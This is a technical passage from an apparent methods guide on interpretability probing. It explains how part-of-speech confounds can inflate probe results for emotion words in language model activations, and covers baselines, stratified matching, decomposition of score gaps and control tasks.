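| Adjective | 81 | 8,877 |

Closed classes generally need fewer latents than open ones. Bondielli and colleagues interpret this mainly as a difference in how many word forms each class has, and advise against concluding that the model has a neater concept of "determiner" than of "adjective". English has few determiners, so a latent for "the", another for "a" and a handful more would cover nearly all of them without any latent representing determiners in general. In simple test sentences where the determiner was always "the", the determiner latents responded the same way every time.

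Together, the groups for all 17 tags contain only 498 of the 131,072 available latents, and 12% of these 498 belong to more than one group. A classifier that used only these latents to choose among the tags had an accuracy of 0.87 and a macro F1 of 0.76 in cross-validation. With 498 latents chosen at random from the rest, accuracy was 0.24 and macro F1 was 0.16. The SAE row in the earlier table probably refers to the same set of 498, because the paper describes that probe as using about eight times fewer features than the activations, and 4,096 / 498 is 8.2.

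The classifier's results for rare tags are a reminder of how precision depends on prevalence. For X, it had a recall of 0.88 but a precision of only 0.14. With 331 such tokens among 177,410, that precision corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 1%. (These figures cover 70% of the treebank, so they probably describe the data used for fitting.)

The groups are much less exclusive than the classifier's accuracy suggests. Bondielli and colleagues measured this on held-out text with a score called distinctiveness. For tokens with a given tag, they divided the rate at which the tag's own group was active by the sum of the rates for all 17 groups. The score is 1 if no other group is active, and about 0.06 if all groups are active equally often. The average score was 0.27. Adjectives scored 0.305, and the adjective group was active on 94% of them. An average adjective therefore activated latents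 from about three groups.

Grammar explains some of the overlap. The adjective latents often responded to nouns, which can modify other nouns as adjectives do, and the verb latents responded to nouns such as "drink" that are also verbs. Overlap was greater in a set of simple sentences such as "I see the dog", where an average of about five groups were active on each word. The right group was active 94% of the time, but only 19% of all active groups were right, partly because some latents respond to whichever token comes first.

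Anyone who finds a latent that is active on emotion words therefore has no single adjective latent to compare it with. The latent could be one of 81 that each cover some of the adjectives, and its overlap with emotion could come from the particular adjectives it covers.

The results depend little on the choice of layer. Repeating the analysis at layers 2 and 15 gave groups of 530 and 501 latents and similar accuracy, although the number of latents used for individual tags varied with depth. The groups were also less distinct at layer 2, with an average score of 0.15.

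### Other models and earlier evidence

Researchers found grammatical differences inside Transformers well before anyone applied SAEs to them. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained the same architecture on three tasks: translating, predicting the next word and filling in hidden words. They measured how much the vectors for a group of tokens changed from one layer to the next. Prepositions, conjunctions and other classes made up of common words generally changed more than the rest. They also had less influence on other tokens, as measured by preventing those tokens from attending to them. The results resembled those for common and rare words, so frequency may explain them as well as grammar does.

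Later work looked at single neurons, the units in a model's feed-forward blocks. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting points to find neurons that respond to the same text in every copy. Only 1% to 5% of neurons did. To interpret these, they labelled tokens with the language-processing package spaCy and calculated how much of a neuron's variance each label explained. Many neurons responded to basic grammatical features such as negation, plurals and verb forms. These syntax neurons were spread throughout the network.

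The variance test depends on class balance, so it can favour common labels. Suppose a neuron's average activation is two standard deviations higher on tokens with a label than on tokens without it. If half of all tokens have the label, the label explains 50% of the neuron's variance, but if only 1% do, it explains about 4%. A neuron for a rare grammatical feature is therefore easier to miss than one for a common feature, even if both respond equally strongly.

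The broadest survey is *Model Internal Sleuthing* by Li and Subramani (2025), which covers six languages and 25 models, from the original BERT to models with 8 billion parameters. Their probes predicted a word's inflection, such as plural, past tense or comparative. This is nearly the same as predicting part of speech, because their English data contained only nouns, verbs and adjectives, and a past-tense word must be a verb. On Llama-3-8B, a linear probe was 91% accurate at the input, about 97% in the middle layers and 96% at the end. For every model they tested on English, accuracy was between 90% and 98% at each of the five depths they list, whereas a word's identity generally became harder to read in deeper layers. Accuracy was somewhat lower for Turkish, which has many more word forms, at around 80% to 90%.

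Li and Subramani also moved activations along grammatical directions, which they computed as differences between mean activations, for example the mean for words ending in "-ing" minus the mean for past-tense words. In most models, adding such a vector to a word's activation changed the probe's prediction at least 98% of the time. This shows that a difference of means captures grammar very well, so a difference-of-means probe for emotion could also pick up grammar. The experiment doesn't establish that the model uses these directions, because Li and Subramani measured only the probe's output and not the text the model would write.

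Part of speech is also related to how closely models' predictions agree. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared models that differed only in their random seed. At the end of training, the models' predictions agreed more closely where the next token was a function word, such as a determiner or pronoun, than where it was a noun, adjective or verb. A regression that also accounted for word frequency supported this result.

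### Putting word tags on tokens

Researchers need a rule for transferring word-level tags to tokens, and three of these studies used three different rules.

| Study | Rule | Source of the tags |
|---|---|---|
| Bondielli and colleagues | The word's first token represents it | Gold tags |
| Li and Subramani | The word's last token represents it | Annotation in Universal Dependencies treebanks |
| Fehlauer and colleagues | Each token gets the tag that covers most of its characters | The automatic tagger in NLTK, a Python toolkit |

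The rules can give different results for a contraction such as "didn't". Universal Dependencies treats it as two words, the auxiliary "did" and the particle "n't", but a tokenizer may split it into "didn" and "'t". The last-token rule assigns "did" the activation at "didn" and "n't" the activation at "'t". The majority rule gives the same result, because three of the four letters in "didn" belong to "did". But under the first-token rule as Bondielli and colleagues describe it, both words get the activation at "didn", because it is the first token that overlaps with each of them. The same activation then enters the data twice, once labeled as an auxiliary and once as a particle, so no probe can classify both correctly.

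For ordinary long words, the last token has an advantage over the first because the model has processed the whole word by then, and the ending often indicates the part of speech, as "-ness" does for nouns. Li and Subramani chose the last token because earlier work suggests that a model assembles the meaning of the whole word there, though they acknowledge that it may not be the best choice for every model.

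The majority rule labels every token, so a word split into three tokens counts three times. Rare words tend to be split into more tokens, which gives them extra influence on the probe. Fehlauer and colleagues also dropped any token without a majority tag and any token whose tag was unknown. If an emotion study did this, it would be worth checking that the dropped tokens weren't mostly from one of the two sets.

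A study should use the same rule for selecting positive and reference tokens. If it took only the last token of each emotion word but every token of other words, a probe could succeed by detecting the ends of words.

### Tagger errors and ambiguous words

Few corpora have gold tags, so most researchers rely on an automatic tagger. Gurnee and colleagues used spaCy, Voita and colleagues used Stanford's CoreNLP, and Fehlauer and colleagues used NLTK without reporting its error rate.

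A tagger's error rate for the whole corpus is of little use to a researcher, because errors can cluster in the words that matter. Many emotion adjectives are also verb forms. For example, "frightened" is an adjective in "the frightened child" and a verb in "the noise frightened the child". Suppose a tagger labels 60 of the 600 emotion adjectives in the invented corpus as verbs and makes no other mistakes. Its error rate is only 0.06% of all tokens, but the group labeled as emotion verbs now has 160 members, and 60 of them, or 38%, are adjectives. An effect that exists only among adjectives could easily show up in that group and look like an effect among verbs.

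The safest check is to read the tagged emotion words in their sentences, at least for the smallest group. With 100 or so emotion verbs, one person can do this in an afternoon.

Even correct tags can depend on information that an activation doesn't contain. Annotators and taggers see the whole sentence, but a left-to-right model's activation at a word depends only on that word and the ones before it. "Fear" is a noun in "Fear is natural" and a verb in "Fear the dark", yet its activation is identical in both. A probe must therefore give both the same tag and get at least one wrong. Bondielli and colleagues' accuracy of 92% may therefore underestimate how much grammatical information the model's activations contain by the end of the sentence.

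Words that can be several parts of speech have the opposite effect on a probe for emotion. If a probe relies on how adjective-like a token is, it will probably score a noun like "calm" higher than one like "grief", because the activation for "calm" may keep some trace of its adjective use. The overlap between the noun and verb latents on words like "drink" suggests that such traces exist.

### A scorer that knows only the part of speech

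Because part of speech is so easy to read from activations, it helps to know how well a probe for emotion words could do with that information alone. A scorer that ranks tokens only by their part-of-speech tags can measure this. The best ranking for the invented corpus is adjectives, nouns, verbs, then everything else, because it follows the proportion of emotion words in each class.

An emotion adjective scores higher than the 93% of reference tokens that aren't adjectives and ties with the other 7%. AUROC counts each tie as half, so the AUROC for emotion adjectives is 0.93 + 0.07/2 = 0.965. The table repeats this calculation for nouns and verbs and weights each result by that part of speech's share of the emotion words.

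| Emotion word is | Share | Reference tokens it beats | Reference tokens it ties with | Chance of winning | Share × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adjective | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.965 | 0.579 |
| A noun | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.840 | 0.252 |
| A verb | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.695 | 0.070 |
| **Total** | | | | | **0.90** |

A scorer that uses no information about emotion reaches an AUROC of 0.90. The yes-or-no rule "adjective or noun" correctly accepts 90% of the emotion words and wrongly accepts 25% of the reference tokens, so its balanced accuracy is (0.90 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.825.

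The reference shares in this example are invented, but they are close to those in the GUM data, where 6.5% of tokens are adjectives, 16.5% are nouns and 10.5% are verbs. With the GUM shares and the same mix of emotion words, the AUROC would be 0.91.

Random subsampling to equal counts changes neither figure, because both depend only on the shares of each part of speech, which stay the same on average. The AUROC varies little between draws, with a standard deviation of about 0.006. Class weights don't help either, because they multiply all the reference tokens by the same number.

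Balancing can even make the grammatical rule look better. On the full corpus, "adjective or noun" has a precision of 3.5% and an accuracy of 0.75, compared with 0.99 for always answering "no", so it is clearly a poor emotion detector. On the balanced set, its precision is 78% and its accuracy is 0.825, compared with 0.5 for chance. A researcher who saw only the balanced results might well conclude that the model represents emotion.

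The scorer does so well because AUROC on such data mostly compares tokens with different parts of speech. A randomly chosen emotion word and reference token have the same part of speech only 11% of the time. A probe that ranked tokens first by part of speech, and then put every emotion word above every other word within each part of speech, would have an AUROC of 0.954, only about 0.05 higher than ranking by part of speech alone.

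Excluding determiners, punctuation and other classes without emotion words only partly helps. With only adjectives, nouns and verbs as reference tokens, the same scorer still reaches 0.72, because adjectives are more common among the emotion words than among the reference tokens. Its score falls to 0.5 only when the emotion words and reference tokens have the same mix of parts of speech.

This baseline is easy to compute in a real study. The researcher finds the proportion of positive tokens for each tag in the fitting documents, scores each test token with its tag's proportion, and calculates the AUROC on the same test tokens used for the probe. If the probe has an AUROC of 0.93 and the tags alone give 0.90, the relevant gain is 0.03 rather than the 0.43 gain over chance (0.5).

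Tagging errors make the baseline too low. Suppose the tagger replaces 5% of tags with tags drawn at random from the reference mix. The baseline scorer's AUROC then drops from 0.90 to 0.88, while the AUROC of a probe that uses grammatical information in the activations stays the same. The probe's advantage over the baseline grows by 0.02 even if it detects nothing about emotion.

A score close to the baseline does not prove that a probe relies on grammar. A probe that ignores part of speech and detects emotion imperfectly could also reach an AUROC of 0.90, so the score alone cannot distinguish it from a probe that relies on part of speech. Telling them apart requires comparing emotion words with other words of the same part of speech.

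## Comparing tokens within each part of speech

A researcher can choose reference tokens with the same mix of parts of speech as the positive tokens, or keep the existing sets and compare tokens only with others of the same part of speech. Both methods prevent a purely grammatical difference from being mistaken for an effect of emotion. But an effect found only in adjectives can still be mistaken for one that holds across emotion words, and ruling that out requires separate tests.

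### Stratified matching

Stratified matching sorts tokens into groups, here by part of speech, and draws as many reference tokens from each group as there are positive tokens in it. For the 1,000 emotion words in the invented corpus, it draws 600 adjectives, 300 nouns and 100 verbs at random from the 99,000 other tokens. The reference sample contains no determiners or punctuation because none of the emotion words belong to those classes.

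On the unmatched tokens, a scorer that knew only each token's part of speech had an AUROC of 0.90. On the matched tokens, an emotion adjective beats the 40% of reference tokens that are nouns or verbs and ties with the other 60%, so its chance of winning is 0.70. The same calculation gives 0.25 for an emotion noun and 0.05 for an emotion verb. The AUROC is then

0.6 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.50

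which is chance. If activations are sums of concept vectors, as assumed earlier, the grammatical terms in the difference of means also cancel, leaving w = e.

The scarcest group limits the size of the reference set. The corpus has 6,930 ordinary adjectives and 600 emotion adjectives, which allows at most 11 reference tokens per positive token, although verbs alone would allow 108. A ratio of 11 is enough, because going beyond ten hardly improves precision. Matching on several attributes leaves far fewer usable tokens. *Complementary benefits of multivariate and hierarchical models for identifying individual differences*, a brain-imaging study, balanced its training trials by word, colour and condition within each scanning run. The rarest combination set the number of trials for all the others, which in one session left one or two trials per combination.

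Weights can produce the same mix without discarding any adjectives, nouns or verbs. Each reference adjective gets a weight of 600 / 6,930, or about 0.087, each noun 0.017 and each verb 0.009, while all other tokens get zero.

Researchers should match tokens after splitting the corpus into fitting and test documents, and should do so separately in each set. If they match the whole corpus first, the fitting documents may happen to contain more emotion adjectives than matched reference adjectives, and the test documents must then have the opposite imbalance. A probe that learns that adjectives are more likely to be emotion words will be wrong about the test documents, and may score below chance.

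It's also worth checking that the matching worked. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* tried several corrections for the confounds sex and recruitment site, and tested whether either confound could still predict the label by itself. For emotion words, the equivalent check is to rerun the part-of-speech scorer on the matched test tokens.

Matching can itself introduce bias. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) tried to predict gender from brain scans while controlling for brain size. Discarding people until brain size was balanced made the predictions look better than they should have, because the discarded people tended to be hard to classify. Random draws within a part of speech shouldn't favour easy tokens, but an algorithm that selects particular tokens to balance several attributes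 might.

Even on matched tokens, a single AUROC for the whole set is hard to interpret, because 54% of its comparisons are between tokens with different parts of speech. The probe described earlier ranks tokens first by part of speech and then perfectly by emotion within each part of speech. It ranks every pair with the same part of speech correctly and, because both groups of tokens have the same mix of parts of speech, half of the other pairs, so its AUROC is 0.73. Calculated separately for each of the three parts of speech, its AUROC would be 1. These separate scores don't require a matched test set, so the researcher can use every reference adjective, noun and verb in the test documents.

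### Splitting a difference into two parts

The Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition is the standard method in demography and economics for measuring how much of a difference between two groups comes from the groups' different make-up. Evelyn Kitagawa published a version for rates in 1955, and Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder published regression versions in 1973. The method works equally well on probe scores.

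For each part of speech g, let p be its share of the positive tokens and q its share of the reference tokens. Let s be the mean probe score of its positive tokens and r that of its reference tokens. The difference between the two overall means is

gap = Σ p·s − Σ q·r

where the sums run over all parts of speech. Now subtract and add Σ p·r, the mean score that the reference tokens would have if they had the positive tokens' mix. This gives

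gap = Σ p·(s − r) + Σ (p − q)·r

The first sum compares tokens within each part of speech. The second, the composition effect, comes from the different mixes of parts of speech. *Decomposition analysis to identify intervention targets for reducing disparities* (2017) also uses the term "composition effect" and calls the first sum the structure effect.

The next table uses the shares from the invented corpus and made-up mean scores.

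| | Share of emotion words | Share of reference tokens | Mean score of emotion words | Mean score of reference tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 0.60 | 0.07 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Nouns | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Verbs | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Everything else | 0 | 0.64 | – | 0.1 |
| **All tokens** | 1 | 1 | **1.07** | **0.355** |

The gap is 1.07 − 0.355 = 0.715. The part within parts of speech is

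0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.16

and the composition effect is

0.53 × 1.0 + 0.12 × 0.8 − 0.01 × 0.7 − 0.64 × 0.1 = 0.555

So 78% of the gap comes from the grammatical mix. The remaining 0.16 is the gap a matched sample would show on average, and the researcher can calculate it without discarding any tokens. It isn't necessarily all due to emotion, because emotion adjectives may also differ from other adjectives in other ways, for example in frequency.

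A researcher can also apply this algebra to the activations by computing a difference of means within each part of speech and averaging the three vectors with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This gives the direction that matched samples would give on average, but with less noise because it uses every reference adjective, noun and verb.

### The choice of weights

The formula above weights the within-part-of-speech differences by the emotion words' mix of parts of speech. It could equally weight them by the reference tokens' mix and use the emotion words' scores for the composition effect. In the example, this second version cannot be computed for the full reference set, because 64% of the set belongs to parts of speech that contain no emotion words and so have no emotion-word score. If the reference set contains only adjectives, nouns and verbs, the gap is 0.262 and both versions can be computed.

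| Mix used for the first part | Within parts of speech | Composition effect |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion words' | 0.160 | 0.102 |
| Reference tokens' | 0.119 | 0.142 |

The two versions differ by 0.041. This gap is an interaction that arises because the emotion words include more adjectives and the difference in score is also largest for adjectives. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes a three-part decomposition that reports the interaction separately instead of adding it to one of the other parts.

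The choice of weights can change the sign of the within-part-of-speech term. Suppose emotion adjectives score 0.2 higher than other adjectives, emotion nouns score 0.2 lower than other nouns, and verbs show no difference. The term is +0.06 when weighted by the emotion words' mix of parts of speech and −0.06 when weighted by the reference tokens' mix.

Such reversals also occur in real data. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar et al., 2026) compared the death rates of men and women in intensive care across 139 subsets of a hospital dataset. Switching the reference group changed the sign of at least one of the two parts in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with a transformer model. Most reversals were not statistically significant. In one subset, men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. Differences in the patients' condition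 on admission accounted for +2.1 points of this gap with women as the reference group and −0.7 points with men, although the second figure was not clearly different from zero.

Quintero and colleagues recommend always reporting both versions. For a probe, the emotion words' mix is the natural choice for the main result because weighting by it estimates the same quantity as matching. With only three parts of speech, though, a researcher can report the shares and mean scores for each one so that readers can apply any weights they like.

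### An effect confined to one part of speech

Matching doesn't show how widely an effect holds. Take a different category, words about money, and suppose 70% of the positive tokens are nouns such as "rent" and "loan". If money nouns score 0.8 higher than other nouns, and money verbs and adjectives score the same as other verbs and adjectives, the matched gap is

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.56

A gap of 0.56 in every part of speech would give the same pooled figure, so a researcher who saw only that figure could easily conclude that the model represents money in words of all kinds.

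A quick check is to average the parts of speech with equal weights. Here the result is 0.27, less than half the pooled figure, which shows that the largest group accounts for much of the effect. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) reports both kinds of average. It measured how often text generators that choose only among a model's most likely next tokens would exclude the token a human writer had used. When the choice was limited to the ten most likely tokens, content words such as nouns and verbs were excluded 3.53 times as often as function words with all tokens pooled, and 3.69 times as often with each part of speech weighted equally.

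The agreement between the averages is reassuring, but the exclusion rate still varied widely among the function words, from 6.7% for particles to 26.0% for subordinating conjunctions.

Effects in opposite directions can also cancel, so an average near zero isn't evidence that nothing happened. In *Every Part Has Its Role*, Iyer and Shani (2026) trained Llama-3-8B further on sentences in which they had replaced a noun, verb or adjective with a related word. They compared its accuracy on seven tasks with that of a model trained on repeats of the original sentences. When they used synonyms in news text, accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points for nouns and 2.4 for verbs but rose by 3.4 for adjectives, an average change of almost exactly zero. These figures are noisy, because accuracy on one task changed by as much as 31 points from one setting to another.

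The remedy is to report results for every part of speech. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) does this when it compares how well two kinds of language model predict each token. It gives raw and adjusted differences for every broad part of speech, then fits separate models for content words, function words and everything else. The equivalent for a probe is a table listing the number of positive tokens, the number of reference tokens, and the AUROC with its uncertainty for each part of speech. Parts of speech with no positive tokens should be listed as untested.

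### Testing whether parts of speech differ

A tempting way to read such a table is to look for the parts of speech with a significant effect. This is misleading when the groups differ in size. Return to the emotion example, with gaps of 0.2 for adjectives and 0.1 for nouns and verbs, and suppose scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group. With equal numbers of emotion words and reference tokens, the results are:

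| | Emotion words | Gap | Standard error | Gap / standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 600 | 0.2 | 0.029 | 6.9 |
| Nouns | 300 | 0.1 | 0.041 | 2.4 |
| Verbs | 100 | 0.1 | 0.071 | 1.4 |

The gap is identical for nouns and verbs, but by the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors it is significant only for nouns, because there are more noun tokens.

The right test compares the gaps directly. The gap is 0.1 larger for adjectives than for verbs, and the standard error of this difference is √(0.029² + 0.071²), or about 0.076. At only 1.3 standard errors, the difference is too small to conclude that the effect is stronger in adjectives. A regression can test all the parts of speech together by predicting a token's score from its label, its part of speech and the product of the two. The coefficients on the products measure how the label's effect varies between parts of speech. As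 before, resampling whole documents is the safest way to get the standard errors.

A non-significant interaction doesn't show that the effect is general either. The 95% interval for the verb gap runs from −0.04 to 0.24, so the effect for verbs could be zero or larger than the effect for adjectives. Reporting this interval is more informative than calling the verb result negative.

A weak result for verbs can also mislead for another reason. As noted earlier, if each part of speech had its own emotion vector, the difference of means would average the three with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If those vectors were equally long and at right angles to one another, the probe's gap on matched tokens would be six times as large for adjectives as for verbs, even though the model represented emotion equally strongly in both. An interaction test would correctly find that the probe works best on adjectives,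 but the cause would be the mix of parts of speech in the fitting set. Giving the three parts of speech equal weight when fitting would make the gaps equal. To find out whether the model uses one direction or three, the researcher has to fit a separate probe for each part of speech.

### Fitting on one part of speech and testing on another

*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) used linear probes to separate singular from plural words in BERT. The probes were fitted on nouns alone, on verbs alone and on a mixture, using sentences from Wikipedia. The noun and verb probes each worked almost perfectly on their own part of speech, and the mixed probe worked perfectly on both.

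The separate probes suggest that BERT encodes number in different directions for nouns and verbs, whereas the mixed probe suggests a single direction. In the first six layers, the noun and verb probes pointed in roughly opposite directions, and in later layers they were mostly at right angles. In the lower layers, a probe fitted on verbs systematically predicted the wrong number for nouns, and vice versa. Lasri and colleagues suggest that this could be because words such as "hit" are singular as nouns but plural as verbs. The ending "-s" may also contribute, since it usually marks a plural noun ("dogs") but a singular verb ("runs").

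The mixed probe succeeds because a single direction can combine separate directions for nouns and verbs. Suppose plural nouns contain +u and singular nouns −u, while plural verbs contain +v and singular verbs −v, with u and v at right angles. The direction u + v then gives every plural word a positive score and every singular word a negative one. A probe fitted only on nouns finds u, which doesn't separate plural verbs from singular ones. Success on a mixture of parts of speech is therefore weak evidence for a shared representation, even when the probe is perfect on each of them. BERT also seems to use the two directions separately, since erasing the noun direction from verb positions hardly affected its choice of verb form.

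The test for emotion words evaluates probes from three fitting sets on each of three test sets, giving a grid of AUROCs. If the off-diagonal AUROCs are close to the diagonal ones, the parts of speech share a direction. An off-diagonal AUROC near 0.5 means that what the probe learned from one part of speech doesn't help with the other, and one well below 0.5 means the relevant directions are partly opposed.

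AUROC within the test part of speech is a better score here than accuracy. Grammar may shift the scores of all nouns up or down relative to adjectives, so a threshold chosen on adjectives could label every noun positive even if the probe ranks the nouns perfectly. The fitting sets should also be the same size, since a probe fitted on 600 adjectives may transfer better than one fitted on 100 verbs just because it is less noisy. Words that occur as more than one part of speech, such as "love", should be in the fitting set or the test set, but not both.

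Good transfer doesn't rule out a confound that all three parts of speech share. Emotion adjectives, nouns and verbs are all mostly used about people, so a probe for words about people would transfer well too.

### A demanding test of generality

In *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (July 2026), Li and Kim tested whether a probe for grammaticality generalises to new cases and whether it responds to related properties. They fitted difference-of-means probes to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Their main data was BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump", with a separate dataset for each kind of error. For each model, they fitted a probe on each of 40 datasets and tested it on all 40, giving 1,600 combinations.

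A combination counted as a success if its probe was significantly more accurate than probes fitted on shuffled labels and the difference was at least 5 percentage points. This margin was based on results for the word before the error, where there is nothing to detect. Accuracy there stayed within 3 points of that of the shuffled-label probes.

The direction was largely shared across grammatical phenomena. Leaving out combinations whose fitting and test sets were about the same phenomenon lowered the success rate by only about 4% at the word where the error becomes clear and 2% at the end of the sentence. Probes were still more accurate within a phenomenon, by 14% and 7% respectively, so part of the signal was specific to each phenomenon.

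The second test measured whether grammaticality probes also responded to other properties that affect a sentence's acceptability, such as plausibility, truth and how easily a reader can picture the scene. Ideally they wouldn't, but they succeeded on these properties in 11% of combinations, compared with 56% when tested on grammaticality. Li and Kim concluded that their probes respond to both grammaticality and general acceptability, but more strongly to grammaticality. Removing the directions for the other properties barely affected the probes, which supports this conclusion.

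They also reversed a likely confound. Ungrammatical sentences tend to be improbable, so a probe might detect probability instead of grammar. They fitted probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a probe that detected probability would learn the wrong answer. Average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model. For emotion words, one could similarly fit a probe on emotion nouns and ordinary adjectives and test it within each part of speech. A probe that relied on part of speech would learn to score nouns higher, which wouldn't help it separate emotion nouns from other nouns.

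The bar for "success" in this study is low enough that a probe with 56% accuracy can pass. Even in the five strongest models, successful probes on English averaged only about 67%. The share of combinations that succeeded ranged from 8% in the smallest model to 94% in Llama-3.1-8B when measured at the end of the sentence. Each significance test compared 100 random draws with 100 shuffled ones, which shows that the result doesn't depend on the draw but is weaker evidence about new sentences.

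The labels also belong to whole sentences, and the main results use the activation at the final punctuation mark. A token-level study has to deal with differences between words, which don't arise when the activation always comes from a full stop. The design still carries over if parts of speech replace the grammatical phenomena, and if sibling categories such as food words and weather words replace plausibility and truth. An emotion probe fitted on adjectives should rank emotion nouns above other nouns but shouldn't rank food nouns above other nouns.

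Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result with a different method in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. They fitted logistic regression probes on ordinary sentences and copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. The probes generally detected grammatical errors in existing benchmarks better than the models' own sentence probabilities did, but they were worse at detecting implausible sentences, which a probe for general acceptability should also have detected well.

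### Small groups and repeated tests

Splitting tokens by part of speech leaves some groups small, which affects fitting and testing. Bondielli and colleagues suggest that the number of examples partly explains why some parts of speech were easier to recognise than others in their probes.

For the test score, the uncertainty is easy to calculate. Wang and colleagues write AUROC as an average of ones and zeros over all pairs of a positive and a reference token. If the probe detects nothing, each pair has a variance of 1/4, and two pairs that share a token have a covariance of 1/12. (The shared token beats both of the others a third of the time, and 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12.) Adding up these terms gives the standard error

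√((n₊ + n₋ + 1) / (12·n₊·n₋))

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and reference tokens. The table applies this to a test set as large as the invented corpus.

| | Emotion words | Equal number of reference tokens | All reference tokens of that part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 600 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| Nouns | 300 | 0.024 | 0.017 |
| Verbs | 100 | 0.041 | 0.029 |

With 100 verbs in each set, a probe that detects nothing will have an AUROC between 0.42 and 0.58 about 95% of the time. An AUROC of 0.56 is within that range for verbs, but for adjectives, with 600 in each set, it is more than three standard errors above chance. Using all 10,890 reference verbs lowers the standard error for verbs to about 0.029, and only more emotion verbs would lower it much further. If dependence between tokens makes each set of 100 verbs equivalent to 21 independent ones, as in the earlier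 example, the standard error is about 0.09.

The formula treats the probe as fixed. To account for the fitting step, the researcher can repeatedly shuffle the labels, refit the probe and score it again. The labels should be shuffled within each part of speech, so that each class keeps its original mix of parts of speech.

Testing more groups also raises the chance of a false positive. With a 5% threshold and independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is 14% for three parts of speech and 58% for all 17 Universal Dependencies tags. Running three tests at each of 32 layers would give about five false positives on average if the probe detected nothing.

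Li and Kim used the Holm–Bonferroni method to correct for multiple comparisons. For three tests, the method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares them with 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05, and stops at the first one above its threshold. With p-values of 0.004, 0.03 and 0.04, only the first effect counts as significant, because 0.03 is above 0.025 and the method stops there.

A correction for multiple comparisons is needed when a researcher would report an effect if any part of speech showed one. It is not needed for a claim that the effect exists in every part of speech, because all the tests must then succeed and a 5% threshold for each is strict enough. Requiring all the tests to succeed does make it easier to miss a real effect. If each of three independent tests has an 80% chance of detecting it, the chance that all three do is only 51%.

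### When grammar is part of the category

Matching on part of speech can remove too much. Words for actions are mostly verbs, so matching compares "run" and "throw" with verbs such as "know" and "own". This removes the difference between actions and things, which is arguably part of what makes a word an action word. A model could represent that difference well and still score poorly on the matched test. The objection applies less strongly to emotion words. Many of them are adjectives because English often describes emotions as states that people are in, so matching may remove part of their meaning too.

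The composition effect also reflects a real difference in the data. Quintero and colleagues note that a difference in death rates between two hospitals could come from the patients' health or from the quality of care. If it comes from the patients' health, the difference is still real, but it isn't evidence about the quality of care. Similarly, emotion words in the invented example do score 0.715 higher than other tokens, and someone who wants to find them in running text can use that whole difference.

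The unmatched comparison measures how well a probe finds emotion words in ordinary text, whatever information it uses. The matched comparison tests whether the probe can distinguish those words from others with the same part of speech. Only the matched result is relevant to the claim that a model represents emotion as something beyond grammar. If being a verb is part of the definition of the category, the unmatched result is relevant as well.

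Since readers may disagree about the definition, a study should report both AUROCs, along with the part-of-speech baseline. For example, a probe might have an AUROC of 0.93 against all other tokens, where part of speech alone gives 0.90, and an average AUROC of 0.70 against words of the same part of speech. Emotion words missing from the word list may also have lowered the 0.70 average.

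## Word identity, frequency and position after part-of-speech matching

Matching gives the emotion words and the reference tokens the same shares of adjectives, nouns and verbs, but the words themselves can still differ. If the labels come from a word list, the two sets share no words, because "happy" is always an emotion word and "wooden" never is. Suppose the 600 emotion adjectives in the invented corpus are occurrences of 60 word types (distinct word forms), and the 6,930 other adjectives are occurrences of 1,400. A probe could learn which set each of these 1,460 words belongs to without learning anything about emotion.

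A linear probe can memorise such a list, because 2,000 points in 4,096 dimensions are almost always separable, even if their labels are random. At the model's input, every occurrence of "happy" has the same vector, so the adjectives give only 1,460 distinct points, and a linear probe can almost certainly label them all correctly. In later layers, occurrences of the same word have different vectors, which makes memorising harder but far from impossible. Testing on new documents doesn't expose the problem, because they mostly contain the same words.

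### Control tasks

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring how well a probe can memorise. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the word types in the corpus.
2. Give each type a random label, drawn so that each label is about as common as in the real task.
3. Give every token the label of its type, regardless of context.
4. Fit the same kind of probe to the same activations with these labels, and measure its accuracy on test data.
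5. Subtract this control accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The random labels are unrelated to grammar or meaning, so a probe can predict them only by memorising each word's label. The highest possible control accuracy is the share of test tokens whose word also occurs in the fitting data, plus whatever guessing adds on the rest.

Hewitt and Liang tried this on part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, using the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model. They compared linear probes with small neural networks that have one hidden layer. "Rank 10" means that the linear probe reduces the activation to ten numbers before predicting a tag.

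| Probe | Real tags | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

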